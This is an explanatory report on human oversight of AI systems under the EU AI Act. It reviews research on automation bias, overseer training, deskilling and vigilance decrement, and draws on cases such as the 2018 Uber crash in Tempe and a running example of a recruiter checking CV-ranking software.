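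Elish does not claim operators are blameless. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down, possibly at a streamed television show. But Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while that software was driving. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car alerted the driver 0.2 seconds before the collision. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the driver might face charges.

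Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. Investigators had nearly two years after the first overdose to trace the cause, and the public learned of a software fault rather than an operator's mistake. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a well-publicised accident.

Duties on working conditions could ease or worsen this problem. A company that can prove it gave the recruiter training, a light caseload and a stop button may find it easier to blame the recruiter for a bias that no individual could have noticed, but a company that broke a legal caseload limit would find that harder. Much depends on whether courts treat compliance with the staffing duty as a defence.

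### Replies to the sceptics

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply that people must define effective oversight before they can usefully debate whether oversight works. They see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What it means for the recruiter | What can undermine it |
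|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Changing the ranking really changes who gets an interview | Time pressure |
| Epistemic access | The recruiter knows enough to spot a bad ranking and correct it | Time pressure, exhaustion, automation bias |
| Self-control | The recruiter can stay attentive and carry out a decision | Exhaustion, automation bias |
| Fitting intentions | The recruiter wants to prevent harm | Conflicting roles, exhaustion, automation bias |

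On this account, the failures that Green describes come from missing conditions, some of which an employer can supply. For example, a recruiter whose job is to find the strongest candidates may be reluctant to correct an unfair ranking if that means inviting people who look weaker on paper. A lighter caseload would not remove this conflict between roles, but giving the fairness check to someone else might.

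Sterz and colleagues say the first three conditions are what moral responsibility requires. This helps with Elish's cases, because an overseer who lacked any one of them does not deserve the blame. A safety driver who relied on a warning that came 0.2 seconds before impact had no causal power, although one who was watching the road might have had some.

The reply is weak because naming the conditions does not show that anyone can meet them. Sterz and colleagues themselves describe monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders and the oversight becomes ineffective. Some of the factors they list as harmful are also hypotheses that still need testing. A sceptic could accept all four conditions and still argue that, for some systems, no staffing roster will meet them.

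They also mention a design that avoids part of Bainbridge's problem. The system produces a set of answers that has a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this has made joint human-AI decisions more accurate, and people don't have to check every output of a system that usually outperforms them.

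*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that one person watching individual outputs is often not enough. It divides oversight into three layers: *real-time* oversight of individual outputs, *systemic* oversight of patterns over time, and *compliance* oversight, which enforces legal and contractual obligations. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report on one patient, a developer might notice that the system's accuracy is drifting, and a compliance officer might order retraining after reports from patients.

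The layers matter in the recruiter's case too, because an analyst with data on thousands of rankings could probably spot the bias against employment gaps that a single recruiter might never notice. A law that regulated only the recruiter's working day would leave out this check. But adding people can blur responsibility. Gaube and colleagues found a risk of this between two designated overseers when they applied their framework to a hiring case. They also concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI models or agents interact, and that such systems might need limits built in before deployment.

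Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. The idea of institutionalised distrust comes from democratic theory, in which citizens can trust a government partly because elections and courts guard against officials who abuse their power. Laux derives six design principles from it, mainly for public bodies. They include justification, periodical mandates and collective decisions.

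Periodical mandates would rotate the outside auditors who check AI systems, so that they do not go easy on a developer to win repeat business. Laux proposes this for auditors rather than front-line overseers, and warns that auditors could lose expertise through rotation. Collective decisions make it harder for one badly motivated person to determine the outcome, and individual biases may cancel out, but only if they differ. Two recruiters who have seen the same ranking may lean the same way, so the second should probably judge the applications without seeing it.

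Laux sees much merit in Green's demand for evidence, at least where workable benchmarks exist. Deaths and injuries provide a fairly clear benchmark for safety. But people disagree about what makes a hiring decision fair, so a successful test of fairness could create false certainty.

### Which objections depend on working conditions

Deployers can counter lost skill by scheduling regular practice, which is Bainbridge's remedy. Automatic approval also stems partly from working conditions, since nobody can study 600 applications properly in a morning. It is less certain that better conditions would stop people overriding outputs they should have accepted. Green calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question but thinks some improvement is likely, for example if people make a preliminary decision before they see the system's suggestion.

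The charge that oversight creates false security also depends on how well overseers perform. Research cited by Laux suggests that people initially trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved. That trust is misplaced only if the human's involvement does little good.

Other objections hold no matter how well the deployer treats its overseers. A well-rested driver still cannot respond to a warning that comes 0.2 seconds before a collision, and a lighter caseload does not help someone who has no independent way to tell a good output from a bad one.

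Better conditions for overseers also can't fix a system whose purpose is unjust. Green gives the example of police facial recognition. Even if officers caught every false match, the city would still have a surveillance system that many residents oppose, and good oversight could make that system harder to challenge. This is a strong argument for banning some uses of AI, but it is little help in deciding how to staff the uses that remain legal.

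The objection about blame can be partly answered. The overseer nearest to a failure is easy to blame however shifts are arranged, but lawmakers can decide who is liable, and good records can show who made the important choices.

### What a sceptic would ask of deployers

A sceptic would want the logistics company to consider, before it buys the software, the two questions Green suggests: how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the system is. A trustworthy system can make most decisions that need little discretion, and too much human involvement may even make those decisions worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the system is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default and use the algorithm only if tests show that it improves their decisions. Hiring needs considerable discretion, so even good ranking software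 would have to pass such a test.

Green would start with quick, cheap experiments with lay people, then study practitioners in a laboratory, and continue monitoring once the system is in use. For the recruiter, the trial should use a realistic caseload, because someone who does well with 20 applications a day may not do well with 600. The company would compare recruiters who use the software with recruiters who don't, and count both the software errors its users caught and the correct rankings they reversed.

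The company should also name the manager who is accountable for choosing the system, and give someone the data and time to look for patterns across rankings. Recruiters would need regular practice in judging applications without the software. The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist already includes such practice as a periodic test.

If recruiters fail the trial, the company could improve the software or reduce the caseload and repeat the trial. If the recruiters still cannot oversee the software, the sceptic would say the company should not use it. Article 26 does not require deployers to prove in advance that their overseers can do the job.

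Refusing to use a system can also do harm. In the earlier example, the recruiter working alone made 40 errors and the software made 10, so rejecting the software because the recruiter could not improve on it would leave more applicants with the wrong result. For decisions that need little discretion, Green's approach would allow a trustworthy system to run largely on its own, without the pretence that a person checks each output. The AI Act leaves little room for this in high-risk uses, because it requires human oversight even where an overseer would make the decisions worse.

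## Whether training helps people catch AI errors

Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers to have the necessary training but doesn't specify what they should learn. For the recruiter, training could mean a briefing on how the ranking software works and where it is weak, a warning that people rely too readily on such software, practice on rankings that contain mistakes, or years of experience in judging applicants. In experiments, practice on failures has a large effect, but apparently only on the kind of failure that people practised. Warnings help somewhat, and expertise in the job seems to help, though experts still miss some errors. Researchers have hardly tested whether briefings about the system help.

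### Early experiments with warnings and practice

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes experiments in which students kept a simulated aircraft on course while watching gauges and a map. A computer aid alerted them when something needed a response. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed in two ways. Sometimes it gave no alert when a gauge entered its danger zone, and a student who then failed to respond made an *omission error*. At other times it gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges, and a student who obeyed made a *commission error*. In one experiment with 80 students, those who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The aid still improved performance overall, from about 84 to about 89 correct responses in 100.

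Skitka then tested whether instructions could reduce these errors, using 144 students who worked alone or in pairs.

| What the students learned | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to make these two errors | 2.59 |

Only the students who learned about the errors did significantly better than the rest. Showing half of the students the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no difference, and neither did adding a second crew member. A banner telling the recruiter to check each ranking would therefore probably achieve little, but half an hour of training on the errors people make might help.

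Even the best-informed students followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, and no version of the training reduced omission errors. Training may have helped only with wrong instructions because people can check an instruction on the screen, while a missing alert gives them no cue. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same difference when they published the experiment in an aviation psychology journal. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with that conclusion, since the warning reduced only one kind of error and did not eliminate it.

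Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested practice instead in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). They taught 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and proposed repairs. All the students heard that the aid could fail, and half also saw it miss two of ten faults during training. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred.

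When the aid first missed a fault in this test, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. By the next missed fault the gap had almost closed, at 22% and 18%. The students who had only heard about failures had apparently learned the same lesson from one real failure. Learning this way is harmless in a simulation, but in a hospital the failure that staff learn from might harm somebody.

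The practice did not carry over to a different kind of error. At the last fault the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no real difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students who had practised on wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system any more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to learn which function of a system is unreliable and continue to trust the rest.

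More checking would not have prevented every error, because one in five of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had already looked at every reading they needed to disprove it.

These were small experiments with students, and Bahner and colleagues analysed only 23 people. Both teams tested participants soon after training, so neither can show whether the gains would last a month.

### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

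Recent trials have studied professionals using language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

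Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points averaged over all six cases. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the planted errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points on average. Doctors could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

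The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped, and untrained doctors might have done worse. But the course lasted 20 hours, far more than many deployers would provide, and these doctors still had a serious weakness after it. An employer could not reasonably treat a certificate from such a course as proof that its staff will catch errors.

People also find it hard to tell when AI has misled them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* compared 185 medical students' diagnoses before and after they consulted AI. Using AI made 65 of them more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they could tell that it had changed their minds but not whether it had helped. Asking overseers whether they feel able to spot errors is therefore a poor test of whether they can.

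Information about the specific case may help people catch errors more than general knowledge of AI does. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI, who received wrong recommendations in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors. These cues are part of the product, so under the AI Act the provider would be mainly responsible for them, but a deployer could ask for them when buying a system.

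### Whether expertise in the job protects people

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
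|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to readers' accuracy when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they still got over half of the cases wrong. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy with a good system might conclude that it could replace its senior readers with junior ones, and would discover its mistake only after errors occurred.

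Other studies also found that wrong AI output misled people with more experience less. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 doctors training in breast imaging and found that seniority protected against AI errors much more strongly, though the size of the effect is uncertain with so few people. Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with paid online participants on questions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the online participants 76% of the time.

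Studies cannot randomly assign people to twenty years of practice, so some of this protection may arise because people who are better at catching errors stay in the profession. Deployers also mostly hire expertise rather than teach it. Expertise fits under "competence" in Article 26 more naturally than under "training", and the evidence suggests that a good course does not replace it.

There is much less evidence on recruiters. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* reviewed earlier work on AI-based preselection of applicants and found surveys of HR staff's opinions of such systems, but no study of automation bias in using them. A recruiter rarely learns whether a rejected applicant would have done well, while a radiologist can often compare a reading with a later biopsy. Experience may therefore protect recruiters from automation bias less than it protects radiologists.

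### When training makes people reject correct outputs

Showing recruiters faulty AI rankings in training may make them distrust sound ones too. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, describes forecasting experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred human forecasts, even where humans made up to twice as many errors. In a study of psychiatric treatment decisions, clinicians who were more familiar with the system followed its recommendations less often, whether these were right or wrong.

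*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports a similar result. Some participants first answered wrongly, then saw an AI give the correct answer with a written explanation. Of those with no experience of AI, 77% switched to the correct answer, compared with 51% of those with some experience.

The Pakistani doctors may have had this problem too. In an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained doctors diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. But the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. They must have ignored, missed or overruled much of its correct advice, although we can't tell which from the overall scores.

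A calculation shows why this matters for a duty to train staff. Suppose the recruiter's software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. Before a course on AI errors, the recruiter overrides 40% of the wrong recommendations and 2% of the correct ones. Afterwards, the recruiter is more suspicious and overrides 60% of the wrong ones and 6% of the correct ones. Assume every override of a wrong recommendation corrects the error.

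| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (of 50) | 20 | 30 |
| Correct outputs overturned (of 950) | 19 | 57 |
| Errors remaining | 49 | 77 |

After the course, the recruiter catches 10 more errors, an increase of half, but also wrongly overturns 38 more good outputs. Wrong results therefore rise from 49 to 77, which a trainer who counted only errors caught would miss. The recruiter's *d′*, the measure of how well someone tells good outputs from bad, is about 1.8 both before and after, so the course has made the recruiter more suspicious but no better at judging outputs. It might still be worthwhile if a missed error did at least 3.8 times as much harm as a wrongly overturned output.

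The result depends heavily on how often the software is wrong. If 500 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the same change in behaviour would reduce the remaining errors from 310 to 230. This recruiter breaks even when one in six recommendations is wrong, and below that rate the course increases total errors.

The high error rates in the experiments are a reason for caution about their results. In the trials of trained doctors with flawed advice, half of the recommendations were wrong, and in the mammogram study 30% were wrong after the first ten. When errors are that common, being suspicious of the advice improves decisions. A deployer whose system errs once in fifty cases could copy a training method that worked in the laboratory and end up with worse decisions.

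*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of presenting AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so most overrides were unnecessary. Richer displays made people follow the AI more often without making them much better at telling when it was wrong. Between the plainest display and the richest, the share of correct advice that participants followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Their ability to tell correct advice from wrong, measured as *d′*, was about 0.3 with the plainest display and 0.4 with the richest, both close to the score of 0 expected from guessing. The study did not test training, but a training course could easily have a similar effect, making people follow AI advice more or less often without making them much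 better at spotting errors.

### Losing skill through routine use

If expertise offers some protection, a deployer has reason to worry about anything that erodes it. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Many clinics now use AI that highlights suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that endoscopists in Poland did without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share of these examinations in which the endoscopists found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

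That is a drop of about a fifth. But the study compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so part of the drop could be due to differences between the patients or in which examinations the doctors did without AI. The study also does not show whether the doctors had lost the ability to see adenomas or were merely less attentive when the highlighting was off. Practice would help with lost ability, but inattention might need a different remedy.

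Learning with AI may improve skill in some settings. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who trained with AI later achieved better quality measures than those who trained conventionally. This retrospective study covered only six endoscopists, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that AI always makes people less capable. Beginners may learn from what the software highlights, while experienced doctors have more existing skill to lose.

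Aviation regulators have acted on the risk of skill loss for years. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration has repeatedly told airlines that pilots must maintain their manual flying skills and keep checking whether automated outputs are reasonable. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* recounts that investigators of the Air France Flight 447 crash listed the lack of training in manual handling at high altitude among the contributing causes. The airline association IATA now advises pilots to fly by hand regularly.

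Pilots practise mainly to be ready to take over when the autopilot disconnects, whereas the recruiter seldom has to take over and mostly needs to notice that something is wrong. Gaube and colleagues treat these as separate forms of oversight, *handover* and *error detection*, and practice for one may not be ideal for the other. Still, someone who can no longer judge an application unaided has little to compare the ranking with.

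A duty to practise without the system could also do harm if people practised on real cases. An endoscopist who switches off a useful detector may miss a patient's adenoma. The logistics company could avoid this by giving recruiters old applications with the rankings removed and comparing their choices with an experienced panel's.

Overseers could also judge each case before they see the system's output, which would give them regular practice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends this for clinicians, along with simulations that include deliberately wrong AI advice, but tests neither. Judging first takes time, and a recruiter who had to do it for 600 applications would have little reason to use the software. A deployer could instead require it for a random sample of cases.

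### What a training duty could specify

Regulators could require deployers to teach overseers how the system works, where it tends to fail and how people come to rely on it too much. Overseers need some of this knowledge, and Skitka's experiment gives direct but modest support for warning them about typical errors. No such evidence supports requiring a minimum number of hours. An inspector could easily check that requirement, but the trial of doctors with 20 hours of training shows that it guarantees little. The kind of general course that satisfies the AI literacy duty would be weaker still, since it need not cover the system in question.

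Practice on failures has better support, provided the rule specifies which failures to include. Given the results of Bahner and colleagues, a requirement to "include examples of errors" would be too loose. The deployer should list the main ways its system goes wrong and include each one in the exercises. For the CV software, that would mean strong applicants it ranks too low and weak ones it ranks too high. The exercises should also contain plenty of correct outputs, so that people learn when to accept the system's output. Practice before someone starts work is separate from inserting test errors into live work, which is meant to maintain attention.

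A pass standard is hard to write. It should count both errors caught and correct outputs overturned. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, a realistic test with 20 errors needs 400 applications, which would take more than 13 hours at two minutes each. Even then, a recruiter who catches 70% of errors in the long run could easily score from 10 to 18 out of 20. A shorter test with a higher error rate would be practical, but it would encourage candidates to be suspicious. Such a test can probably identify people who clearly cannot do the job, but it would be unfair to dismiss someone over a point or two. No trial has yet shown that overseers who pass such a test catch more errors at work.

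The evidence for refreshers after updates is indirect. If practice helps only with familiar failures, an update that changes how the system fails could make the old practice useless. It would make sense to require new exercises when the provider changes the model in a way that affects its errors, but not after cosmetic updates. These experiments do not justify a particular interval, such as once a year. Similarly, the Polish figures and the experience of aviation make practising without the AI a sensible precaution, but they do not show how much practice people need.

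A larger trial could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign working professionals to no training, a briefing on the system, a briefing with warnings about over-reliance, or practice on failures. Participants would then use a system that is wrong about as rarely as it would be in real use. The researchers would count both the errors participants caught and the correct outputs they overturned, then test everyone again six months later, including on a kind of error the training had not covered. If the people who had practised still caught more errors without overturning more correct outputs, lawmakers could write practice into the statute with some confidence. If the advantage had disappeared, a single course before someone starts work would be hard to defend as a legal safeguard, and researchers would next need to test how often people have to repeat it.

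## How attention falls during monitoring and what restores it

A trained overseer catches an error only if they are paying attention when it appears. When a system is nearly always right, hours may pass before anything needs a response, and people are bad at staying alert while they wait. Psychologists have measured this many times with people who watch a display for a rare signal. Their results support breaking up long watches and giving the watcher something to do. It is less clear how far these results apply to the recruiter, who reads one application after another at their own pace.

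### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrew searching for submarines by radar noticed fewer blips the longer they watched, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his laboratory test, observers spent two hours watching a clock hand move in regular steps and reporting its occasional double jumps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research with tank crews in mind, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly.

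In later experiments the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. But detection falls within three minutes in a test that Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) describe in *Beyond detection rate*. People in the test watch a stream of images and report the few that stay on screen for 1.12 seconds instead of the usual 0.8.

Mackworth also looked for ways to stop the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A deployer that responds to missed errors by reminding staff to concentrate will probably achieve little.

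### Depleted or bored

Psychologists explain the decline in two main ways. The first, which *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* calls resource depletion, is that watching is demanding work that uses up a limited mental capacity. The second is that too little happens to hold a person's attention, so the mind wanders.

There is evidence for both depletion and underload. People who monitor displays rate the work as more mentally demanding than mental arithmetic, and in one experiment their self-rated fatigue rose by 120% during a 40-minute watch. Both findings fit depletion. Mackworth's telephone call fits underload better, since a call breaks the monotony without offering much rest.

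The two accounts imply opposite remedies, because a depleted overseer needs less to do and a bored one needs more. Klein and Feltmate expect no single theory to cover every case and think several causes often operate at once. If they are right, a rule that prescribed only rest or only stimulation would suit only some oversight jobs.

Expectations also seem to matter. People often start a watch expecting more signals than there are, and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that found strong support for this as a major cause of the decline. The adjustment is sensible, but it still leads overseers to miss more errors.

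### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss rare targets, from the start of a watch as well as over time. In an experiment modelled on airport baggage screening, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when about one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) sets out a possible model of how people search when targets are rare. In this model, they stop searching each image sooner and want stronger evidence before they report anything, but their ability to tell a target from a harmless object does not change.

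If these figures carried over to AI, better software would make its overseer less useful. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and the overseer misses 16% of them. The overseer removes 84 errors and 16 get through. If the provider then reduces the errors to 10 and the overseer misses 30% of those, only 3 get through. The public is much safer, but the overseer now removes only 7 errors per 1,000 outputs. The deployer will find the overseer's salary increasingly hard to justify, and the overseer may find it hard to see the point of the job.

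### Less able to see errors, or less willing to flag them

An overseer who catches fewer errors late in a shift may have become worse at recognising them or more reluctant to intervene. The hit rate alone cannot distinguish the two, but the false-alarm rate helps. A more reluctant overseer also overrides fewer correct outputs, while one who has become worse at recognising errors overrides more correct outputs.

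Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well a person can tell cases that should be flagged from those that should not. The *criterion*, written *c*, measures how much evidence the person wants before flagging something. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues calculate it as *c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)], and a higher value means greater reluctance to flag. The table compares an overseer at the start of a shift with two ways the same person might perform two hours later.

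| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |
| Later, if more reluctant | 70% | 2% | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Later, if less able | 70% | 30% | 1.0 | 0 |

In both later cases the overseer misses three times as many errors as before. The overseer who has become reluctant to flag errors can still spot them as well as before, and might flag more if managers stopped complaining about false alarms. The overseer who has become less able to spot errors needs relief or a clearer display, and encouraging them to flag more would mostly produce more false alarms.

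Klein and Feltmate trace a dispute, ongoing since the early 1960s, over whether people miss more signals as monitoring continues because they grow reluctant to report them or because they become less sensitive to them. By the late 1970s, reviewers thought growing reluctance almost always explained at least part of the decline, and often all of it. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell too, with a fairly large average effect size of 0.71.

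Critics replied that the apparent loss of sensitivity might be an artefact. In many vigilance tests people raise almost no false alarms, so the false-alarm rate cannot fall much further. If only the hit rate can drop, growing reluctance to respond looks like lost sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to look for the names of four-legged animals. People raised more false alarms when the researchers added the names of other creatures as lures. When the researchers compared only the responses to targets and lures, they found that reluctance still grew but sensitivity no longer fell.

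Klein and Feltmate accept that false-alarm rates near zero can produce a misleading result, but reject the conclusion that sensitivity never falls. They also raise a third possibility, that people sometimes stop looking altogether. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports the view that motivation and effort drive much of the change, which would let employers control some of it.

Deployers will have the same difficulty interpreting their own data. If recruiters hardly ever override a correct ranking, a fall in their overrides during the afternoon could mean that they have become more reluctant to override, that they are less able to tell wrong rankings from correct ones, or that they are not watching the screen.

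### The crash in Tempe

The fatal Uber crash that Elish discusses happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated why the person behind the wheel of the self-driving car was not watching the road. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), combines video from inside the car with phone and vehicle records.

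The operator had completed a three-week training programme and had travelled the route 73 times with the system in control. On the night of the crash, the operator's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. The operator looked down towards it for nearly a third of the time, once for 26.5 seconds. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond, but the operator looked up with about one second left.

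Fatigue was not a factor, according to the NTSB. Uber's policy required a break only after four and a half hours, but the operator had been driving for about 45 minutes, so a stricter limit on hours would almost certainly have made no difference.

Uber's staffing and supervision mattered more. About five months earlier, the company had started testing with one operator in each car instead of two, after it installed a tablet that made it easier to log events. The remaining operator had to watch the road and occasionally look away to use the tablet. The NTSB concluded that the change added to the operator's tasks and removed a safeguard, since a second operator can notice hazards and remind the first to pay attention.

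Uber also had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible breach. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones, while the Tempe centre alone employed 254 operators. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked the video of the operator in the crash. Uber told operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot over the brake, partly to keep them vigilant, but it seldom checked that they did so.

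The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's ineffective supervision and its lack of measures against *automation complacency*, meaning poor monitoring by people who have come to rely on a system. When testing resumed in December 2018, each car again had two operators. A new camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor whenever the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem, but it did not measure their effect.

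Watching a television show is a choice, unlike the gradual lapses of Mackworth's observers, so better-timed breaks might not have prevented it. The NTSB still regards such prolonged distraction as typical of people who supervise reliable automation. A staffing law should therefore require deployers to check whether their overseers are watching, not only tell them to. One way is to use gaze cameras, although these intrude on workers and cannot detect whether someone facing the road is thinking about it.

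### Why reviewing cases is different

Most overseers of high-risk AI, like the recruiter, work through cases that stay on the screen until they decide, rather than watching a moving scene. The best evidence on such work comes from breast screening, where Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the decisions of 360 experts on mammograms from more than a million women in England. Screening detected cancer in fewer than 1% of the women.

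The experts found cancer at the same rate throughout runs of up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. They also raised fewer false alarms as a run went on. The share of women they recalled for more tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a run to 3.24% at the 200th woman, and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. In a programme that screens two million women a year, that difference amounts to 28,400 unnecessary recalls.

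The researchers used records from everyday practice, so they could not assign experts to long or short runs. But they had data from an earlier trial in which two experts read the same batch in opposite orders. Recalls fell as each expert worked through the batch, so difficult cases at the start cannot explain the pattern. The pattern also appeared when runs of the same length were compared, so it does not arise merely because quicker readers work for longer.

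Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss a Norwegian study of about 610,000 women. Over the first 100 cases, the experts detected 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women, a fall of 5%. They also made 10 fewer false recalls per 1,000, or 50 fewer for each cancer missed. This looks more like the experts raising their threshold for recall than a collapse of attention.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest several reasons why their experts did better than radar operators. A tumour stays in the image, whereas a radar blip disappears. The experts also decide how long to look and when to rest, the images vary, and they care about the patients. What the recruiter has to check also stays in view, and the recruiter may be able to decide how long to look and when to rest, unless the employer sets a quota. Too many cases or alerts can take away these advantages.

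Someone who reads mammograms has to examine each image to reach a decision, but the recruiter can accept the software's ranking without opening the application. Inattention in AI oversight may therefore mean skipping cases rather than searching them badly. The English data cannot show how often people would skip cases.

### Short stints, rotation and breaks

Mackworth's results led to advice that people should keep constant watch for no more than 30 minutes, and some regulators have set similar limits. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite British rules under which staff who screen cervical samples take a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and EU rules under which airport baggage screeners take one every 20 to 30 minutes.

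A rough calculation shows how much such limits could help. Suppose a person monitoring a control-room screen catches 85% of errors at first, declines steadily to 75% over half an hour and stays there. Working alone for two hours, they catch about 76% on average. Two people who relieve each other every 30 minutes average 80%, provided each recovers fully while away. If they switch every 15 minutes, they average 82.5%. A 30-minute limit recovers less than half of the loss because most of the decline comes early. The drawback of frequent handovers is that whoever takes over has to find out what has been happening.

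The gain may not appear in real work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners in which one group worked for the usual 20 minutes and the other could stop at any point up to 60. Both groups detected the same share of simulated threats, though detection fell over time when bags arrived quickly. The study was small and could easily have missed a modest difference, but it does not support a strict 20-minute limit. Screeners also reported being more engaged when they could choose when to stop.

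Breaks have better laboratory support. In one early experiment on a task like Mackworth's, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Not every later experiment has found a benefit, however, and breaks can have a drawback in case review. The breast-screening experts recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day, 4.7% after shorter breaks and 3.2% late in a long run, but they detected no more cancers when they recalled more women. Making them stop every half-hour would probably have led to more unnecessary tests.

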